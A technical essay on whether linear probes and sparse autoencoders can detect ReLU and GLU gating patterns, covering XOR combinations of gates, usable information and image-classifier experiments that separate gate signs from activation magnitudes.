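
A ReLU network's output depends on its gates, but a probe or an SAE may not be able to detect them. A linear probe can read any single gate from the vector that enters the layer. Reading a gate is harder after the layer has compressed its hidden units into a shorter output vector. No linear probe can read certain combinations of gates, even from a vector that shows each gate separately.

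### Single gates

A linear probe on the layer's input x can reproduce a ReLU unit's gate on every input by using the unit's own weights and bias. In a GLU layer, a probe can likewise reproduce the sign of either branch, g or u, by using that branch's weights and bias.

A linear classifier can match the gate exactly, but a linear regression can't, because a weighted sum can't jump from 0 to 1. If x follows a normal distribution and the gate is on half the time, the best linear regression explains only 2/π, or about 64%, of the gate's variance. A mediocre R² for a gate may therefore reflect the choice of score rather than missing information.

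Most current language models normalise the residual stream before each MLP. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the stream h by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. If we absorb these scales into the gate weights w, a unit without a bias has

g = w·h / rms(h)

The denominator is always positive, so g has the same sign as w·h. A linear probe can therefore recover the gate from the stream before normalisation as well as after it.

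If the gate has a bias, a linear probe on the unnormalised stream can no longer recover exactly whether the unit is on. For example, with w = (1, 2) and a bias of −0.5, the vectors (3, −1) and (1, 0) both have w·h = 1, but their root mean squares are 2.24 and 0.71. Normalising and adding the bias gives g = −0.05 for the first and 0.91 for the second, so only the second turns the unit on. The boundary between on and off is a cone, which a flat boundary can only approximate. A linear probe on the normalised vector still recovers whether the unit is on exactly.

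The model already contains the weights needed to read a gate this way, so nobody needs to train a probe for it. Researchers usually train probes to find a property such as sentiment or grammatical number, which may depend on many gates at once, and they tend to probe the residual stream after the MLP has added its output.

### After the down-projection

An MLP's last step, the down-projection, multiplies the hidden activations a by the matrix W_down. Suppose it turns 16,000 hidden activations into a vector y of 4,000 numbers. Infinitely many hidden vectors would give the same y, but most of them never occur because the layer's input also has only 4,000 dimensions. So y may still determine every gate, but the function from y to the gates need not be linear.

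A layer's output can determine which unit is active even when a linear classifier can't recover this. Suppose a layer has two output dimensions and three hidden units with output weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and at most one unit is on at a time, with any positive activation. The output then identifies the active unit, and unit 3 is on exactly when both coordinates are positive. No linear classifier can apply this rule. When unit 3 fires weakly, the output might be (0.1, 0.1), which lies inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 5). Unit 3 is off at all three corners, but any linear boundary that puts the corners on one side also puts (0.1, 0.1) on that side.

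This is a small case of the gap between linear representation and linear accessibility that Garg and colleagues study. The output y is a weighted sum of the units' output vectors, so it represents the activations linearly by construction. A linear probe v for unit i computes

v·y = aᵢ (v·dᵢ) + Σⱼ aⱼ (v·dⱼ)

where dⱼ is the output vector of unit j and the sum runs over the other units. The first term is the signal and the sum is interference. If at most k units are active, with activations no larger than 1, the interference stays below ε as long as each overlap v·dⱼ is smaller than ε/k. Random directions have overlaps this small once the number of dimensions reaches roughly k² log(m)/ε², where m is the number of units. For a fixed small k, the number of readable units can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

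Garg and colleagues also prove that no arrangement does much better. With far fewer than (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions, at least one probe must overlap substantially with k other units, all in the same direction, so an input that turns on those k units will mislead it. The same limit applies when each feature is either on or off and the probe only has to distinguish the two.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) applies these formulas to a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once. A nonlinear decoder then needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one about 20,000. A typical transformer width of 4,096 is enough for the nonlinear decoder but not for the linear one. For 16,000 hidden units with 50 active, the same formulas give about 290 and 3,700 dimensions. These are only orders of magnitude, because the formulas leave out constant factors.

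The limit may also be too pessimistic for real models. It applies to a probe that must work for every possible combination of k active units, and ordinary text may never produce the worst combinations. However, SwiGLU units are almost never exactly zero, so many weak activations may add to the interference.

After the MLP, the residual stream is h′ + y, where h′ is the stream that entered the layer. Applying a unit's gate weights w to this sum gives w·h′ + w·y. The first term has the sign of the gate, assuming RMSNorm and no bias as before, so a probe using w still recovers the gate unless w·y has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude. A gate can therefore stay readable for several layers even if the down-projection's output y does not preserve it, but each layer adds another term that might reverse the sign.

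A probe can also succeed without pointing along the unit's output vector. Garg and colleagues construct examples in which the direction that represents a feature is almost perpendicular to the direction used to read it. Comparing probe directions with the columns of W_down is therefore a poor way to check whether a gate is readable.

### Combinations of gates

Suppose a probe receives the exact outputs of two hidden units, h₁ and h₂. Each output is 0 or 1, and the four patterns are equally likely. The label is 1 when exactly one unit is on and 0 otherwise. This is the XOR function, and no linear method can recover it from h₁ and h₂.

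Units 1 and 2 are each on in half of the cases with label 1 and half of the cases with label 0, so neither is correlated with the label. The best linear regression predicts 1/2 for every pattern, and its R² is 0.

A linear classifier can do somewhat better. The rule "h₁ + h₂ > 0.5" is right for three of the four patterns and wrong only when both units are on, so it reaches 75%. To get all four right, a classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b would need

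w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 (one unit on)
b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 (neither or both on)

Adding the two conditions in the first line gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding those in the second gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so the maximum accuracy is 75%. Reaching 75% on balanced XOR data therefore doesn't show that the vector partly encodes the label as a direction.

The label equals h₁ + h₂ − 2h₁h₂, so a linear method can recover it once the vector includes the product h₁h₂. A unit in a later layer can compute this product as r = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), which is 1 when both units are on and 0 otherwise.

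| h₁ | h₂ | Label | r = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) | h₁ + h₂ − 2r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Path features contain products of gates across layers, and an SAE with interaction terms adds products of latents. For more than two units, the analogous label (whether an odd number are on) also needs products of more than two gates. With three units, it needs the three pairwise products and the product of all three gates.

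A linear probe on the individual gates can recover many other combinations. It can detect whether all, most or at least one of a set of units are on by applying a threshold to a weighted sum of their gates. It can also detect whether a gating pattern is close to a fixed template, because the number of gates that differ from the template is a linear function of the gates. A class whose inputs all have similar gating patterns is therefore easy for a linear probe to identify, but a class that combines two opposite patterns, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), can be impossible.

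The answer changes if the probe is given only the layer's input x. A simple threshold on the two gates detects "both units are on", but in the space of x this condition holds where two half-spaces overlap. The overlap is usually a wedge, which no single flat boundary matches.

XOR also arises inside a single SwiGLU unit. The activation SiLU(g)·u is positive when g and u have the same sign and negative when they differ, which is the reverse of an XOR of their signs. If the unit has no biases and x and −x are equally likely, a linear probe without a bias predicts the activation's sign correctly exactly half the time, because replacing x with −x flips the probe's answer but leaves the activation's sign unchanged. Adding a bias to the probe helps only a little. If g and u are independent standard normal variables, predicting "positive" whenever g + u exceeds about 0.95 is right 62.5% of the time.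 Of the two common definitions of an on/off state in a GLU layer, a linear probe can therefore recover the sign of g, which is linear in x, but generally not the sign of the activation.

Whether a label is an XOR depends on what the network represents. In the Othello experiments that Lee and colleagues discuss, linear probes read a piece's ownership (the current player's or the opponent's) well but its colour (white or black) poorly. Colour is the XOR of ownership and whose turn it is. A piece is white if it belongs to the current player and white is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and black is to move. If a network represents ownership and turn as two separate directions, a linear probe can't read colour from them.

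#### What an SAE does with the same two units

An SAE with two latents can copy the vector (h₁, h₂), using one latent for each unit, with zero reconstruction error on all four patterns. Yet neither latent alone carries any information about the label, and no weighted sum of the two gives the label. Zero reconstruction error shows that the SAE has kept the vector, but not that it has recovered every property the vector determines.

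A larger dictionary might do better. It could have three latents that compute ReLU(h₁ − h₂), ReLU(h₂ − h₁) and ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). These latents respond to "only unit 1", "only unit 2" and "both". This SAE also reconstructs every pattern perfectly, and its sparsity loss is lower because it uses 0.75 active latents on average, compared with 1 for the two-latent version. The label is now the sum of the first two latents, but still no single latent matches it.

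This solution doesn't scale to whole gating patterns. Twenty units have over a million possible patterns, so a dictionary with one latent per pattern would need about as many latents as the largest SAEs in Gemma Scope. A real SAE can have latents for only some combinations, and training favours those that help it reconstruct the vector using few active latents.

### Usable information

In the two-unit example, the units together determine the label. Shannon's mutual information between the units and the label is therefore one bit, the maximum for a yes/no label, but a linear regression can use none of that information.

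Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that covers both cases. They first choose a family V of prediction models. For a vector X and a label Y, they then measure how well the best model in the family predicts Y:

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average value of −log f(y|x) for any f in V

The usable information is the improvement over the best model in V that has to predict Y without seeing X:

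I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible model, this equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with normal errors of a suitable fixed variance, it equals R² times the variance of Y. For the XOR label, the first choice of V gives one bit and the second gives zero.

Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, also gives zero weights. Neither unit correlates with the label, so no small change from zero weights reduces the average loss. Because the loss is convex, this is the global minimum. A logistic probe trained on equal numbers of the four patterns therefore predicts a probability of 1/2 for every input, even though a linear rule with 75% accuracy exists.

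Xu and colleagues illustrate the definition with encrypted messages. An intercepted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but it is useless to a reader without that computation. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same idea to neural representations, where a highly nonlinear encoding can hold much information about a property even though a restricted reader can use little of it.

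More exactly, a linear probe misses information about a label in sense (2) if the usable information is low for linear models but high for some richer family of models. The gap depends on which richer family a researcher picks, so anyone who claims that linear probes miss information carried by gates should name that family.

Processing a vector can't increase the Shannon information it carries about a label, but it can increase the usable information. Adding r as an input alongside the two units in the example raises the R² of a linear regression from 0 to 1, although r is computable from h₁ and h₂ and so adds no Shannon information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that a computed feature can only make existing information more usable. Much of the computation in a network's layers does this.

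### When the combination becomes linear later

Defenders of linear methods can reply to the XOR example that if a network needs the XOR of two gates, some later unit has to compute it, and afterwards the label may be linear. A researcher whose probe fails at one layer should therefore try later ones before concluding that the property is nonlinear. In a language model, the scores for the next token are typically a linear function of the final normalised vector, so a linear probe on that vector can find any distinction the model expresses as a consistent preference for one token over another.

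The reply doesn't cover every case. Unit r is in an MLP's hidden layer, which many SAEs never read, and the down-projection may mix its output with that of other units. The network could also use the combination for an intermediate step and then overwrite the result. If the network never uses a combination, the argument doesn't imply that it becomes linear anywhere.

Linear probes can recover some combinations of features even when those combinations have no obvious use. The blog post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* describes tests on LLaMA-2-13B with statements about cities. Half the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". Linear probes on a middle layer detected with near-perfect accuracy whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present (the XOR of the two features). In a copy of the model with shuffled weights,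 probes could still detect each word but reached at most 75% accuracy on the XOR.

Attempts to find the effect elsewhere gave weaker results. One reader combined the Alice label with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model and reached at most 75%, which the simple "at least one" rule can also score. Others used the much smaller Pythia-70M and beat 75% only in the last layer at one training checkpoint. A possible explanation for the effect, raised in the discussion, is that some units help compute both features and so respond a little differently when both are present. A probe can pick up this difference if it is systematic.

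Simple arithmetic shows how little nonlinearity this takes. Add the arbitrary unit q = ReLU(0.7h₁ − 0.4h₂ + 0.1) to the two-unit example. Nobody designed it to compute XOR, but its outputs for (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 0.1, 0.8, 0 and 0.4. A probe that reads h₁, h₂ and q can match the label exactly:

label = −0.67 − 3.67h₁ + 1.67h₂ + 6.67q

Almost any unit whose gate switches somewhere among the four patterns would let a linear probe read the XOR, though the probe needs larger weights if the nonlinear difference is small. So if an XOR is readable at a later layer, the network may have computed it for a purpose, or the probe may have assembled it from a by-product.

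### When linear decoding is too easy

A wide enough layer contains many such by-products, which weakens the evidence from successful probes in general. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) argues this from a classical result about random features. Suppose an untrained network computes d random nonlinear functions of its input. If the target is smooth enough relative to the kernel that these functions approximate, some weighted sum of them comes as close to the target as desired once d is large enough. The required d grows in proportion to the number of target variables and to the square of a measure of their complexity.

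Kutluozen and colleagues therefore define a stricter property. Let z be the variables that generated the data, such as the positions of objects in a picture, and let z̃ be the same variables after rescaling to unit variance with no correlations. A network's feature vector f is a linear world model of z if

f(x) = W z̃(x) + μ + ε(x)

where the residual ε is uncorrelated with z̃ and its total variance is at most σ² times that of W z̃. When σ² is small, most of the variation in f is a linear image of z. An accurate probe shows much less, since z may occupy only a few minor directions in f.

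They propose three tests that a linear world model should pass:

- *Reverse predictivity* turns the probe around and predicts f from z. The reverse R² is the share of the variance in f that a linear function of z explains.
- *Spectral concentration* asks whether the leading principal components of f, the directions in which it varies most, are linear functions of z.
- *Out-of-distribution generalisation* asks whether a probe trained under one set of conditions still works under another.

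Forward and reverse prediction can differ greatly. If f consists of two latent variables and 98 unrelated coordinates, all with equal variance, a probe recovers the latents perfectly but the reverse R² is 0.02. Two latents can explain at most as much variance as the top two principal components, so Kutluozen and colleagues also report the reverse R² as a fraction of this maximum.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested the measures in a simulation with two latent variables. A fixed set of 256 random cosine functions scrambled the latents, and a two-layer ReLU network processed the result. Without training, the network's forward R² approached 1 at a width of about 100, while its reverse R² leveled off near 0.2. Training a network of width 1,024 to report the latents brought the forward R² to 1.000 with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The reverse R² was 0.9935 with weight decay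 and 0.7841 without it. They had expected the reverse R² to be higher with weight decay, because reading a variable from a low-variance direction takes large weights, as in the formula with q above.

The network with weight decay had about 1,988 different gating patterns on 2,000 test points, so nearly every point had its own. Its output was still almost exactly a linear function of the two latents. Many gating patterns can therefore produce a representation that is linear at the next layer, so counting them doesn't tell us whether linear probes will miss anything there.

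Trained image models fell between the extremes. On artificial scenes, a probe on the image model DINOv3 recovered the positions of people and animals with a forward R² of 0.88. The reverse R² was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the same architecture with random weights. In one of the two drawing styles, the trained model reached 35% of its ceiling, while the random-weight model reached 5%. When Kutluozen and colleagues trained a probe on features averaged over the image in one style and tested it on the other, the correlation between its predictions and the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65.

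These tests have limitations that matter for gates. Reverse predictivity measures variance, so a variable in a rare or weak direction scores low even if the network relies on it. A single gate among thousands would almost always look unimportant. A variable that follows a curve also scores low, even if the network encodes it faithfully. The spectral test only partly separated trained from untrained networks at the largest width in the simulation, where the untrained ones scored 0.71.

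### What nonlinear probes add

A nonlinear probe can compute the label in the XOR example exactly, using one hidden unit, ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), and direct connections from h₁ and h₂ to the output. If a nonlinear probe succeeds where a linear one fails on the same vector, the vector contains information in a form that the linear probe can't use.

But the hidden unit used here is part of the probe, not the model. Given a layer's input, a probe with no limits could compute every gate in that layer and then carry out the remaining layers. Given the whole text, it could compute everything the model computes from it. Its success would therefore be evidence about the input rather than the model. Larger probes also need more data, and the error bound that Xu and colleagues prove for estimates of usable information grows with the complexity of the probe family. Running the same probe on an untrained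 network helps show how much it can extract without any learned structure in the network.

Sparse coding is a more restricted kind of nonlinear decoder. For each activation vector, it runs a separate search through a given dictionary of directions to find a few that together reconstruct the vector. The search is nonlinear but uses no labels. An SAE's encoder replaces the search with one learned step, which may depend on which features tend to occur together in its training data.

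Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared these methods on artificial data with known features, testing them on combinations of features withheld from training. With the true dictionary, sparse coding identified the target feature with about 97% accuracy, even with 10,000 features. When it had to learn the dictionary, it still beat a linear probe on data with up to 500 features (92% against 83%) but did worse than the probe with more features. SAEs gave no consistent advantage over linear probes. Replacing an SAE's encoder with the full search barely helped, because the SAE's dictionary directions were wrong.

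The differences are small in real language models. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, probes averaged 95.8% accuracy on sparse codes, 95.6% on raw activations and 94.6% on SAE latents. These tasks use familiar combinations of features, on which linear methods should do best. Nobody has yet tested real text for the failure seen in the artificial data, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language.

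## Experiments on image classifiers that separate gates from magnitudes

A ReLU unit computes its gate and its magnitude from the same weighted sum, so a trained classifier's accuracy doesn't show which of the two it depends on. Researchers have separated them in image classifiers by giving a new network the gates of an old one, by replacing activations with ones and zeros, and by classifying images from their gating patterns alone. In most of these experiments, the gates carried much of the information about an image's class. But a linear classifier can often predict the class from the gates too, so these results are only limited evidence that linear probes miss information.

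### Gates from one network, weights from another

Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, gave each unit two weight vectors, u for its gate and w for its value:

output = 1(u·x ≥ 0) · (w·x)

Gradient descent can't train u, because a small change in u almost never changes the gate. Fiat and colleagues therefore drew u at random and left it fixed. A network with one hidden layer of these units is linear in its remaining weights once the layers are merged, which makes it easier to analyse. They proved that such a network can fit m random examples in d dimensions with roughly m/d units, close to the fewest possible. They found that these networks often behave like ReLU networks, although in some problems a ReLU unit's use of the same weight vector for gate and magnitude leads training to a better solution.

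If random gates are enough, the gates don't need to learn anything. Lakshminarayanan and Singh tested this in deeper networks with the two-network design from their fixed-gate theorem, in which a feature network supplies the gates and a value network produces the output. Three arrangements competed with an ordinary ReLU network:

- *Random gates*: the feature network keeps its random initial weights, and only the value network learns.
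- *Frozen learned gates*: the feature network is a copy of a ReLU network already trained on the task, and the value network learns from scratch.
- *Jointly learned gates*: both networks learn together, with a steep sigmoid in place of the on/off gate so that gradients can reach the feature network.

The table gives test accuracy in percent on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), which have ten classes each. SGD and Adam are two training algorithms. The last column gives the share of the accuracy gap between random gates and the ReLU network that disappeared with frozen learned gates.

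| Task and network | Random gates | Jointly learned | Frozen learned | ReLU network | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, SGD | 95.85 | 97.86 | 97.10 | 97.85 | 63% |
| MNIST, fully connected, Adam | 96.02 | 98.22 | 97.82 | 98.14 | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, SGD | 58.92 | 63.21 | 63.06 | 67.02 | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, Adam | 64.86 | 69.45 | 71.40 | 72.43 | 86% |
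| CIFAR-10, convolutional with average pooling, SGD | 67.36 | 74.57 | 78.52 | 78.90 | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with average pooling, Adam | 67.09 | 77.12 | 79.68 | 80.32 | 95% |

Lakshminarayanan and Singh claim, based on these results, that almost all useful information is in the gates. The last two rows support the claim best. In the other four, frozen learned gates closed 51% to 86% of the gap.

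The claim also depends on the baseline, because "almost all" refers to the advantage of learned gates over random ones, not to everything the network learned. With random gates, the pooled network trained with Adam reached 67%, while guessing would give 10%. Training the weights alone therefore accounted for 57 of the 70 points that the ReLU network gained over guessing. On MNIST, the network with random gates came within about two points of the ReLU network.

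Learned gates mattered for that last part of the accuracy, and they improved steadily during training. Lakshminarayanan and Singh saved a ReLU network every ten epochs (passes through the training set) and trained a new value network with each set of gates. Gates from epoch 10 gave about 72% accuracy, and gates from epoch 60 gave 79.43%. The kernel method that corresponds to an infinitely wide network learns no gates and reached 77.43%.

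Frozen learned gates come from a network already trained on the class labels, so they reflect those labels. A value network that learns from them is similar to a probe. Its success shows that the gates contain enough information to recover the class, but not that the original network's magnitudes lacked that information, because no arrangement supplied trained magnitudes without trained gates.

In a follow-up, Lakshminarayanan and Singh applied the gates to the value network's layers in the wrong order. With four layers there are 23 wrong orders, and on average these did not significantly change accuracy on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The new weights evidently did not need to rebuild the original network's layer-by-layer features.

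The same paper tested the deep linearly gated network, in which a linear classifier on the pixels could reproduce any single gate. Versions of VGG-16 and ResNet-110 built this way kept at least 83.78% of the ordinary networks' accuracy. Simple gates can therefore support a classification that is far from linear in the pixels, because the value network combines many of them.

### Replacing activations with on/off values or path counts

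A value network has to learn new weights for its gates. Jung, Choi and colleagues instead kept the trained weights and changed the activations in *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations* (2024). One layer at a time, they replaced every positive activation with 1, rescaled the layer by a single constant, and ran the rest of the network as usual. They did no further training, so the resulting accuracy is a lower bound on how much class information the on/off values hold.

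On MNIST, replacing the activations in the first or last layer of a small convolutional network with on/off values preserved more than 90% of the information needed for classification, as measured by accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell when Jung and colleagues did this to a middle layer, but stayed close to the original when they did it to the last convolutional layer. Accuracy tended to fall less for layers with fewer active units. VGG-16, trained on the much larger ImageNet photograph collection, also classified well with on/off values in its last layer, though its accuracy fluctuated from layer to layer.

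Another set of experiments replaced each activation with its path count, the number of active paths that reach the unit from the input. Setting every weight to 1 and passing an input of ones through the open gates gives this count. Path counts did better than on/off values on MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10 or with VGG-16.

A unit's number of active paths is a poor proxy for how strongly it fires. Jung and colleagues compared the two using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. After the ReLU, the correlation was often above 0.7, but largely because units that are off tie at zero. Before the ReLU, it was close to zero in every layer of the CIFAR-10 network. On MNIST, the correlation with the absolute pre-activation reached 0.40 in the second layer but stayed below 0.07 in the three layers after it.

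The on/off values also helped locate objects in pictures. Class activation maps mark the image regions that contribute most to a predicted class. Jung and colleagues tiled four ImageNet photographs into one image and checked whether the map for a class highlighted the right tile. With VGG-16, maps made from on/off values highlighted the right tile 97.4% of the time, and maps made from full activations did so 97.0% of the time. GoogLeNet and ResNet-18 gave similar results. Full activations did slightly better in a different test, which removed pixels in order of importance.

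The results show that the last layers of these classifiers can lose most of their magnitude information without losing much accuracy. But replacing one layer doesn't show that a network could run on gates alone, because the later layers still compute new magnitudes.

### Classifying images by their gating patterns

A more direct approach is to classify an image by comparing its gating pattern with those of the training images, ignoring the network's output. *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, 2014) did this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the labels of the most similar training examples. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, a ReLU network made 161 errors, and the nearest-neighbour classifier made 158 using the gating patterns of the network's last hidden layer.

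Srivastava and colleagues also measured how much the magnitudes would have added. For the CIFAR datasets, they used maxout networks, which pass on only the largest value in each small group of units. The pattern records which unit had that value. The table gives the error rates in percent.

| Dataset | Network | Neighbours on activations | Neighbours on pre-activations | Neighbours on patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
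| CIFAR-10 | 9.94 | 9.63 | 10.11 | 11.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.49 | 37.54 | 41.37 | 43.63 |

Discarding the magnitudes lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.25 to 1.7 points, depending on the comparison. On CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy by 2.3 points compared with pre-activations and 6.1 compared with activations. Magnitudes seem to matter more for a harder task with more classes.

*Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) applied other simple methods to the gating patterns of ReLU networks. Almost every training image had its own pattern, even in some untrained networks whose patterns were of little use for classification, so distinct patterns are not a sign of learning. Patterns from the first hidden layer also predicted the class poorly, while those from the last layer did about as well as the patterns of the whole network.

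Among other methods, He and colleagues applied logistic regression, the usual linear probe, to the gating patterns of fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. It predicted an image's class from the gates with about 50% accuracy, similar to the accuracy of the networks themselves.

*The Sign Code* extends these experiments to smooth activation functions. It writes each activation as a sign times a magnitude,

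h = S · M, with S = +1 or −1 and M = |h|

and calls the list of signs the sign code. For a ReLU unit, S = +1 means the gate is open and S = −1 means it is closed. SiLU and GELU outputs have the same sign as the pre-activation, so their signs also match the usual definition of an open gate. The paper includes tanh too, which is less like a gate because a tanh unit sends an equally strong signal for z and −z.

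The researchers took the sign code of the last hidden layer and classified each test image by a vote among the 15 training images whose codes differed from it in the fewest places. They trained 540 models, covering every combination of:

- three architectures: fully connected feedforward networks, residual networks and vision transformers
- four activation functions: ReLU, SiLU, GELU and tanh
- three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100
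- five training-set sizes, from 1,000 to 50,000 images
- three random starting points

These models were wide and deep, and the sign-based classifier's accuracy closely tracked the full model's across all the combinations. A separate set of 353 CIFAR-10 models varied in width and depth. In shallow or narrow models, the sign-based classifier's error rate differed substantially from the full model's. The gap shrank as both width and depth grew, and fell below three percentage points in the largest models.

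The exact boundary varies with the dataset. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, a feedforward network with eight layers of 1,024 units reached 82.6% accuracy, while the sign-based classifier reached about 78%. With ten layers, the accuracies were 83.0% and about 82.5%.

The researchers also ruled out collapsed activations as an explanation. Late in training, a classifier can produce nearly the same activation vector for all images of one class, so any coarse code would identify the class. But in a grid of SVHN networks, the spread within classes was mostly still larger than the spread between them, and assigning each image to the nearest class average gave at most about 70% accuracy, compared with about 80% for the networks.

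#### What matching accuracy leaves open

Unlike Srivastava and colleagues, the study does not compare the sign-based classifier with nearest neighbours on magnitudes or on full activations. Its results show that the signs contain enough information to classify images, but not how much information the magnitudes contain or whether adding them would improve classification.

A wide sign code also preserves information about the angles between input vectors. For units with random weight directions, the expected fraction of signs that differ between two vectors is the angle between them divided by 180°. Two vectors 30° apart would differ in one sixth of their signs on average, and with 1,024 units the observed fraction would typically be within about 1.2 percentage points of that. The signs therefore record the angles in compressed form, and more accurately as the layer gets wider. Trained weights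 are not random, so this can only be part of the explanation. But it means the gap could shrink without gates having a special role, and linear methods already read directions.

For the vision transformers, the researchers made the code from the signs of the residual stream after the final block. These signs are not gates, because no activation function has just acted at that point. The close match in these models shows that the signs of a vector's coordinates can identify the class, which is a broader finding than one about gating.

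### Flipping signs and randomising magnitudes

Information can be present in the signs without the network using it, so the study also changed the signs and magnitudes inside running networks. It used feedforward networks on SVHN and ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10. In each case, a fraction α of the units in every hidden layer was affected:

1. In the sign test, each selected unit's output changes from h to −h. The error then passes through the rest of the network.
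2. In the magnitude test, the researchers first run the network normally and save every sign. They then run it again, replacing each selected unit's magnitude with the absolute value of a random draw from a standard normal distribution. At every layer, they restore the saved signs.

Flipping 20% of the signs reduced accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing, for both architectures and all four activation functions. Randomising every magnitude left the residual networks with 93 to 95% accuracy.

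The results varied much more across the feedforward networks. Randomising every magnitude lowered accuracy by about 2 points with tanh, 32 with SiLU, 34 with GELU and 36 with ReLU. The SiLU, GELU and ReLU networks still did much better than after the sign flips, but they clearly depended on something that the random magnitudes had removed.

#### The clean signs feed information back in

The magnitude test relies on signs that the undamaged network computed from its correct magnitudes. Magnitudes in one layer help determine the gates in the next, so random magnitudes would change the signs in later layers if the researchers didn't restore them. The test therefore measures whether a network can use a correct set of signs, but not whether it could have produced them without the magnitudes.

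At full strength, the restored signs also make the earlier layers irrelevant. In a feedforward network, the last hidden layer then contains saved signs multiplied by random numbers, and the output layer computes

logit for class c = Σⱼ w_cj · Sⱼ · |ηⱼ| + b_c

where ηⱼ is the random draw for unit j. Nothing that happened in the damaged earlier layers appears in this formula. Although every magnitude in every layer is random, the result is the same as if only the last hidden layer had been changed.

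The paper attributes the resilience of residual networks to their skip connections. Average pooling may also help. ResNet-18 averages each channel over the positions in the image before its output layer. If a channel covers 16 positions and is positive at all of them, the average of the signs times the random magnitudes is about 0.8. If it is positive at 12 and negative at 4, the average is about 0.4. The average is therefore a graded value that reflects how many positions are positive, even though each position supplies only a sign and a random magnitude.

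#### The disturbances differ in size

Flipping a sign moves a unit's output by twice its magnitude. Replacing the magnitude with a random one usually moves it less, so the two tests change the outputs by different amounts at the same α.

Flipping 20% of the signs and replacing all the magnitudes are closer in size than this suggests, at least within one layer. On average, flipping 20% of the signs moves the layer's vector by a squared distance equal to 80% of its squared length. Replacing all the magnitudes would give about 73% if the original magnitudes followed the same distribution as the random ones. Real magnitudes may follow a very different distribution, and the study does not match the sizes of the two changes.

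A greater difference arises in later layers, where sign errors cause further errors, while the restored signs stop magnitude errors from doing so. A fairer comparison would either let both kinds of error spread or repair the network after both.

In ReLU networks, neither test reproduces a real gate switch, which barely changes the unit's output. The sign test never opens a closed gate, because a closed gate outputs 0 and flipping the sign of 0 leaves it at 0. It makes an open gate's output negative, which a ReLU can't produce. The magnitude test, as the paper defines it, gives closed gates a sign of −1 and a random magnitude, so units that should output 0 output a negative value instead.

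### Pushing apart the gating patterns of one class

*The Sign Code* also examines whether a network must produce similar patterns for images of the same class to generalise. The researchers trained feedforward networks on SVHN and measured how often an image's nearest neighbours in sign code shared its class. Across the networks, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.834 with test accuracy.

They then added a penalty that pushes the patterns of same-class images apart. For ReLU, SiLU and GELU networks, it uses a vector g of soft gates, sigmoid(z/0.005), from all hidden layers, scaled to length 1. The penalty is

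L_rep = average of (gᵢ · gⱼ)² over pairs of images i and j from the same class

The penalty is zero when no two images of the same class share an open gate. The researchers phased it in gradually and trained for up to 2,500 epochs. A SiLU network with eight layers of 1,024 units reached 97% accuracy on the training images but only about 40% on the test images. A normally trained network of the same size reached about 83% on the test images. ReLU and GELU networks also lost much of their test accuracy. Tanh networks, trained with a penalty adapted to their signs, lost less.

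The networks could evidently memorise their training images without shared patterns, but they generalised badly. The researchers treat this as causal evidence for the role of the sign code, but acknowledge that the penalty may also affect correlated properties.

If two images share no open gate in a ReLU layer, every unit is zero for at least one of them, so the inner product of their activation vectors is zero. The penalty therefore also removes the similarity in direction that a linear method would use. In the test, generalisation suffers when images of the same class stop sharing active units, but this result can't separate the effect of the gating pattern from that of the activation directions.

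### Splitting the logit into signs and magnitudes

A classifier computes a score for each class, the logit, and chooses the class with the highest. *The Sign Code* splits this score into a part that depends only on the signs and a remainder. For each unit j, let μⱼ(+) be its average magnitude when its sign is positive, and μⱼ(−) its average when negative. Writing μⱼ(Sⱼ) for whichever average applies, the logit for class c is

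f_c = [ Σⱼ w_cj Sⱼ μⱼ(Sⱼ) + b_c ] + Σⱼ w_cj Sⱼ (Mⱼ − μⱼ(Sⱼ))

The part in brackets is the sign-only logit, and the rest is the magnitude residual. Suppose a ReLU unit has an average output of 2 when it is on, outputs 2.5 for a particular image, and has a weight of 0.4 for the class "cat". It adds 0.8 to the sign-only logit for "cat" and 0.2 to the residual. The two parts add up exactly to the logit. Given only that the unit is on, its average output when on is the guess of its magnitude that minimizes the expected squared error.

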